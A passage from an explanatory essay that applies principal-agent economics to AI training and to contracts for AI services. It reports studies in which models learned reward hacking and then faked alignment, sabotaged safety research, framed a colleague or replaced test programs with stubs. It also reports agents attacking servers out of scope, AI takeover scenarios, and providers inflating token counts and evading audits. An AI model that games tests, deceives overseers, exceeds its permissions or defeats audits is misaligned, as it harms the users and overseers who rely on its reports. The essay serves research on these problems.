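| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Like the economists' agent, the later version responds to what it believes someone will reward. The same tendency grew across 14 coding tests that used harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. The model's sensitivity changed much less when the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved.

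These results don't show that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior, whatever the reason, and following the grader may just be a habit that scored well in training. The released o3 also had safety training, which these versions lacked. Still, the results count against the idea that reward only strengthens task-specific habits, because training seems to have strengthened the model's tendency to work out what the grader rewards.

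### Rewarded habits in other settings

If an owner pays a grower to cut corners on tomatoes, principal-agent theory gives her no reason to expect him to steal from his neighbor. But in machine learning, rewarding a policy on one task may change its behavior far from that task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an example in November 2025. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe it and try to reproduce it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

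The Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, using either invented documents or instructions in its prompt. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's training program that allowed those cheats. One cheat was to end the program with a "success" code before any test ran. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research, though it was not rewarded for any of these behaviors.

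Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last method, called inoculation prompting, largely stopped the wider misconduct, although the model cheated as much as before. The model therefore learned different things from the same reward for the same act, depending on how the prompt described the act.

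Other researchers have reproduced the cheating more reliably than the misconduct. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used four openly available models, all of which learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats. When only documents described them, two of the four learned to cheat. In the runs where documents led to cheating, misconduct averaged about 6 to 13% across the tests. Most of it came from one test, in which the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a colleague to win approval for a larger AI trading program. In the worst run, the model framed the colleague 65% of the time. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit in their experiments.

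Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a result closer to Anthropic's. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. The runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned on the researchers' misalignment evaluations. With inoculation prompts, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

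They then tried to give the model the same reassurance in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model spoke well of cheating and defended it in debate, but after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A different set of documents linked cheating to consequentialism, and models trained on those did give more consequentialist answers once they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can break an old one. How a reward changes a model seems to depend partly on what the model already associates with the rewarded act.

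The main negative result comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). They trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks and let them discover the cheats. Both models learned to cheat often and also cheated on some new tasks, but the training made no real difference on Anthropic's six tests of wider misconduct. Models that kept cheating under a prompt that called it a sign of a "broken, misaligned model" didn't get worse in other ways either. Both models can become broadly misaligned when trained on examples of bad conduct, so they aren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a set of tricks instead of a general disposition. The documents used to train models in other studies may also have taught them to see cheating as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character.

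The narrower finding, that cheating spreads to other tasks, is better supported. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which describes a small test bed, also reports that learned cheating carried over to unfamiliar domains. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, first taught models principles that included never gaming an evaluation, but the models still learned to cheat when later training rewarded it. The earlier training still had some effect, as these models cheated less than the original model on text tasks unlike the coding tasks in training.

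### Pay that changes more than the calculation

Economists have found that pay can also change how people see the work. In a well-known study that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, several day-care centers in Israel began to fine parents who picked up their children more than ten minutes late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents seem to have felt some obligation to the staff before the fine, and afterward to have treated lateness as a service they could buy. Economists call this crowding out, because a payment displaces an existing motive. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini found that students who earned a very small sum for each correct answer on a test did worse than unpaid students, while those who earned more did better.

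In 2003 Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offered an explanation in which the agent's underlying preferences stay fixed. A principal often knows more than the agent about how unpleasant a task is, and offers a bonus when she doubts he will do it otherwise. Suppose a worker would get $20 worth of satisfaction from a job but doesn't know whether the effort will cost him $10 or $30. If he takes a $12 bonus as a sign that the job is the hard kind, he still accepts, because the satisfaction and the bonus are together worth $32. But he now expects the job to be hard, so he won't do it again without the bonus.

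With both inoculation prompting and the day-care fine, the effect of an incentive depends on what the act means. The mechanisms differ, because Bénabou and Tirole's worker draws a conclusion about his employer's motives, whereas a training update doesn't require the model to conclude anything. A temporary incentive can have lasting effects on people too, since the day-care parents' old motive did not return when the fine ended.

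Pay can also change who does the job. At Safelite, Lazear traced part of the gain in output under piece rates to more able installers joining or staying. Training is in some ways closer to that kind of selection than to a bonus. It makes some of a system's behaviors more common and others rarer, much as piece rates changed the mix of installers, and it doesn't have to give the system a reason to change.

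### Whether principal-agent theory informs AI risk

The economist Robin Hanson thinks economists' findings about agents help us understand the dangers of advanced AI, though this isn't obvious if reward is so unlike pay. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had described two ways for things to go wrong. In one, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure, such as profits or reported crime, while people gradually lose the ability to get what they actually want. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence, and people eventually lose control of them.

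Hanson reads this as a claim that agency problems become catastrophic as agents get smarter. He says the literature has found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, risk aversion, and agents who are hard to replace or who can coordinate, but has not found that intelligence is one of them. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and they typically predict modest rents. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse with abler candidates. He thinks anyone who considers AI a special case has to make the argument for it.

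Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that the literature offers little evidence either way. Christiano told them that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. Suppose people have 90 units of wealth and AI systems have 10, and later people have 180 and AI systems have 820. People are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 18%, and they might lose a later conflict. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent can earn, but not what the agent does with the earnings afterward.

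Carlier and Davidson also considered the older fear that an AI system might reach its goal by some disastrous method its designers never imagined. Most models rule out that danger by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The models also rarely include a principal who is less capable than the agent. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers that do, after a long search that included asking contract theorists. They added that the models' conclusions depend heavily on their details, so results for employees may not carry over to AI systems. A comment under Hanson's essay calls objections of this kind "generic excuses", since no literature can cover every combination of assumptions. That is fair as a general complaint, but the fear here is specifically about actions the designers did not foresee.

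Gabriel Carroll's result on linear contracts is a partial exception, because the principal knows only some of the actions the agent can take. Suppose the grower gets 25% of the crop and could clear $8,000 on average, after the cost of his effort, by a method the owner knows. He will use an unknown method only if he expects to clear at least that much. The crop must then be worth at least $32,000 on average, and the owner keeps at least $24,000. But this guarantee covers only the value of the crop, so it doesn't protect her if the unknown method poisons a neighbor's well.

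The assumption that the principal knows the possible actions already fails for today's systems. Yudelson and Ivanov designed a set of tasks so that, they thought, no single cheat would work on all of them, but the models replaced the computer's command program with a dummy that always reported success. Khursheed and colleagues point to a more serious case in 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

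The assumption of perfect rationality also fails, though for now this limits the harm. Yudelson and Ivanov's models often tried the first cheat they thought of and then gave up, even when looking through the files would have revealed a better one. A perfectly rational agent would have kept looking as long as the search was worth the effort.

Theorists also assume that the agent arrives with goals that conflict with the principal's. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents already fit this description, citing evidence that they acquire goals such as self-preservation and will deceive people or other agents to pursue them. The late versions of o3 fit it to some extent, since they followed the grader over their developers. But they acquired this tendency during training, whereas the grower disliked hard work before he met the owner. The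 designer can therefore try to change the agent's goals, which an employer can do only to a limited extent.

Most of the theory also assumes that someone can enforce the contract. Designers can usually retrain a system or shut it down, so the assumption broadly holds today. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to Hanson that it might not hold for much more powerful systems. Carlier and Davidson think the assumption is plausible while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforce the contract.

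## Buying work from AI services: where effort is hidden again

A company that buys work from an AI service can't retrain a model that behaves badly, as the model's designer could. It sends a request and gets an answer, but doesn't see which model wrote the answer or how much computation the provider used. The provider is a business with a motive to cut costs. Computation takes the place of the grower's effort, so the economists' theory needs few changes.

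Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the provider usually writes the contract, not the customer. As with other large suppliers, risk aversion probably matters less than it did in the farming example. Limited liability matters more, because a customer can refuse to pay for a bad answer but normally can't fine the provider for it.

### Paying by the token

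Most providers charge a fixed price per token. This is input-based pay, because the bill depends on how much text the model writes and not on what the text is worth. It resembles a cost-plus contract for the quantity of computation, since the provider's computing cost also rises roughly in line with the number of tokens. But the price per token stays the same if the provider secretly uses a cheaper model, so the provider keeps the saving, as it would if it cut quality under a fixed-price contract.

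*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare provider that wants an AI company's most advanced model to summarize its medical notes. Suppose the healthcare provider pays $10 per million tokens, which cost the AI company $6 on its best model and $1 on a small one. If the company uses the small model for some of the notes, its profit on them rises from $4 to $9 per million tokens. The customer may attribute a poor summary to chance, since language models' answers vary anyway.

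A subscription is closer to a fixed wage, and it rewards the provider for using less computation. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) cites a decline in the performance of Anthropic's Claude Code on complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the decline to two design changes, one that let the model decide how long to think and one that set its default effort to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see the changes as raising the provider's profit at users' expense. The changes also made responses faster, which some users presumably wanted.

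### Who counts the tokens

The provider also counts the tokens. The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, but the provider could report four and charge twice as much.

A customer could catch the crudest version of this if the provider had to publish the probability of each token, because a strange split would look implausible. Finding the longest plausible split is computationally very hard, but Artola Velasco and colleagues found that a provider can still profit with a simple method. The provider splits a few tokens, reports the new split if it is plausible, and reports the true one if it isn't. With a small Llama model set to write fairly randomly, the provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% when the model chose from the most likely tokens that together made up 99% of the probability.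 The maximum overcharge fell to 1.8% at 95% and 0.28% at 90%.

A provider that charges by the character has no reason to misreport how it split the text into tokens, but its profit margin then varies from one answer to the next. This pricing still rewards long answers, and it works only for text that the customer can see.

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and customers often pay for them without seeing them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which says that hidden reasoning tokens are "billed as output tokens", and shows one request that used 2,624 of them. A dishonest provider could overstate the number of tokens or have the model write useless reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that an audit should therefore check both the count and whether the tokens contributed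 to the answer.

Several groups have designed such audits. In *CoIn* (2025), an outside auditor checks a coded record of the hidden tokens and tests whether they are relevant to the question. This method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test for visible text. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and sends the provider a series of prompts. After each answer, the score rises if the provider reports more tokens than the model would use on average for that text, and falls if it reports fewer. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, which keeps the chance of flagging an honest provider below 5%. In experiments, the test caught cheating within about 70 answers.

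The auditor needs the model's true next-token probabilities, which a company may not want to reveal. *Token Inflation* (2026) also reports ways to evade both kinds of audit. Reused or invented reasoning got past CoIn with token counts inflated by 1,469% on average. Mixing overstated and understated counts got past a statistical audit of the second kind and still inflated the total by about 51%, even though the auditor could read all the reasoning. *Token Inflation* concludes that openness can't guarantee accurate counts as long as the provider controls the evidence. All of these tests simulated the cheating, so they show that it is possible but not that any company does it.

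### Paying for quality

The alternative is to pay for the result. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) consider a customer who scores each answer automatically and wants the provider to use its best model. Suppose each answer either passes or fails a test. If the best model costs b more per answer than the cheap one, and the two pass with probabilities p_H and p_L, the customer has to pay

b/(p_H − p_L)

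for each pass and nothing for a failure. This is how the owner calculated the tomato grower's bonus, which was $6,000 divided by 0.4.

Suppose b is 1 cent. On easy tasks that the models pass 90% and 80% of the time, the customer pays 10 cents per pass, or 9 cents per answer on average. On harder tasks with pass rates of 50% and 30%, she pays 5 cents per pass, or 2.5 cents per answer. The easy tasks cost more because a pass is weaker evidence of which model did the work. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen found the same pattern with three Llama-based coding models. The contract for a set of entry-level programming problems cost more than the one for a harder set because the models' pass rates were closer together.

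A customer rarely knows the provider's costs. If she knows only an upper limit on the difference in cost, she can use that limit as b, and the contract works for any smaller difference. Using the limit raised payments by about 15% in the coding tests.

With more than two possible scores, the best contract of this kind has the same form as a statistical test. The customer pays for the scores that best distinguish the target model from cheaper substitutes, much as Holmström's principal sets pay as if she were weighing evidence. When a stronger model graded conversations from 1 to 10, the contract with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest scores, a base amount for the middle ones and extra for the highest. The evidence comes only from Llama 2-era models and rough estimates of electricity costs.

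Customers can also pay for a batch of answers. According to *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026), the cheapest way to get good work on a fixed number of tasks is to pay a large sum only if they all succeed. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the better model costs the provider 10 cents more per task but succeeds 90% of the time instead of 70%. To give the provider a reason to use it, a customer paying per success must pay 50 cents each, or $4.50 on average. A bonus of about $3.12 if all ten succeed gives the same incentive and costs only $1.09 on average, if the provider must choose its models before seeing any results. A provider that sees results along the way has no reason to use the better model after the first failure. An ongoing service also has no last task after which to pay the bonus.

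### Paying a share of the value

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the agent choose both a model and how many tokens to spend. The customer sees only the quality of the work and pays the agent a share α of its value. They assume that quality rises with the number of tokens x and then levels off:

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

Here M is the model's highest possible accuracy and k is how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, the agent keeps adding tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns, which gives

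x = ln(α/τ)/k, where τ = c/(Mk)

If the agent's share is below τ, even the first token isn't worthwhile for it. As the share rises, the agent spends more tokens on either model but gains more from the more accurate one, and at some threshold it switches to that model. Models also need some tokens before they can produce any answer, and the cost of these tokens usually raises this threshold.

To set M and k, Sreenivas and Larson ran small open models on 2,962 competition math problems from the MATH dataset and 12,032 multiple-choice questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. They counted the questions each model answered correctly within each token limit, and the curves fitted the results closely. On MATH, accuracy leveled off at 50% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 82% for one with 3 billion.

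The table shows the results of their formulas for these two models, counting the tokens each needs to get started. A percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 unit to the customer, and a token costs the agent 0.005 units on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger.

| Agent's share | Model the agent uses | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Agent's profit | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
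| 0.14 | Smaller | 510 | 43% | 3.5 | 37.2 |
| 0.36 | Smaller | 690 | 47% | 13.6 | 30.3 |
| 0.37 | Larger | 590 | 71% | 14.2 | 44.5 |
| 0.60 | Larger | 700 | 75% | 31.1 | 30.0 |

The customer does best by offering the smallest share that makes the agent switch to the larger model. Offering slightly less can be much worse for her, because the agent then uses the smaller one. If the agent had only the larger model, she would offer about 23%, but with both available, it would use the smaller one at that share. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) considers a provider that earns 20% of the value of each verified software fix. In the example above, a 20% share would get the customer the smaller model.

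Sreenivas and Larson then tested whether a simple learning algorithm could find the threshold. In each of 2,000 rounds, the algorithm received a random share, chose a model and a token limit, answered 16 questions and saw its profit. The table compares the predicted threshold with the share at which the algorithm learned to switch.

| Pair of models | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
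|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B and 3B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek, 1.5B and 7B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Gemma, E2B and E4B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

In some other pairs, the agent never switched models. A small DeepSeek model could reach 75% on MATH, but it needed about 1,000 tokens to get started, so at the assumed prices the agent always chose the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A simulated customer that tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds against a trained agent also settled close to the predicted best share.

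The experiments show that both sides can find the predicted contract by trial and error, but the results are weaker evidence about real markets, because Sreenivas and Larson chose the token costs, mostly so that a switch would occur, and let the customer check accuracy for free. When they replaced the learning algorithm with larger language models, the language models chose the better model more often as the share rose but spent too few tokens.

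The theory treats the agent as a profit-maximizing company, but the model itself may not behave that way. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had models choose between keeping a sure reward and giving up reward to uncover a hazard that threatened another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched choices when their share of the team's reward was close to the predicted level. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 chose to uncover the hazard more than half the time at every share tested. Fable did so in 97.9% of the cases where that choice lowered its own payoff.

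### How paying for results can fail

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that Amazon's 2026 guidance on AI agents encourages outcome-based payments, such as one price for each successful candidate screened and another for each successful hire. They think such pricing could spread if customers demand it. But if a few providers come to dominate the market, only customers with enough bargaining power may get it.

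The two sides may disagree about what counts as success. A hire is easy to verify, but someone with money at stake has to judge whether a screening was "successful". Better evidence costs money, and Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* that checking can use up the whole gain. If an answer is worth $2, and the good model and the only useful check cost $1 each, nothing is left for the customer.

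One proposal is to run a cheap check first and an expensive one only when it is worthwhile. In a test with three OpenAI models, the cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. Under the best contract, the customer paid 3 cents for each long answer without further checks. Short answers were compared with a reference answer, and she paid 47 cents for each one that won. She gained 14% more than under the best contract without this second check, assuming each winning answer was worth $2 to her.

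People who check the work need incentives too. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that paying workers for accuracy alone becomes more expensive as the AI they work with improves. Suppose a careful check takes $1 worth of an employee's effort and catches every mistake. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the employer has to pay at least $10 per correct result to make checking worthwhile for the employee. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the employer has to pay at least $100.

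Work can be of poor quality even when nobody disputes that it succeeded. Code may pass every test and contain a security flaw, and a provider paid for passing tests has little reason to look for it. In one of Malenfant's experiments, automatically rewriting Muse's instructions to raise its score increased the team's success rate from 22.2% to 100%. A buyer who saw only this result would have paid in full, but the model had almost stopped looking for hazards. It had learned that the most attractive option was always the unsafe one, and when Malenfant changed that pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5% or zero.

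Finally, a provider can pick the easy cases, like the surgeon who turns away risky patients. One remedy is to pay more for hard cases. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated market for AI agents, divides a baseline model's cost per attempt at a task by its success rate, and sets the price at five times the result. The table compares this pricing with a flat $2 per solved task, for a provider whose costs and success rates match the baseline's.

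| Task | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Average profit at $2 | Adjusted price | Average profit at adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | $0.20 | 90% | $1.60 | $1.11 | $0.80 |
| Hard | $1.00 | 30% | −$0.40 | $16.67 | $4.00 |

At the flat price, the provider would refuse the hard task. At the adjusted prices, each task earns the provider $4 for every dollar it spends. But the adjustment requires someone to measure each task's difficulty in advance, and a provider can still choose the tasks it knows are easier for its own model than for the baseline.
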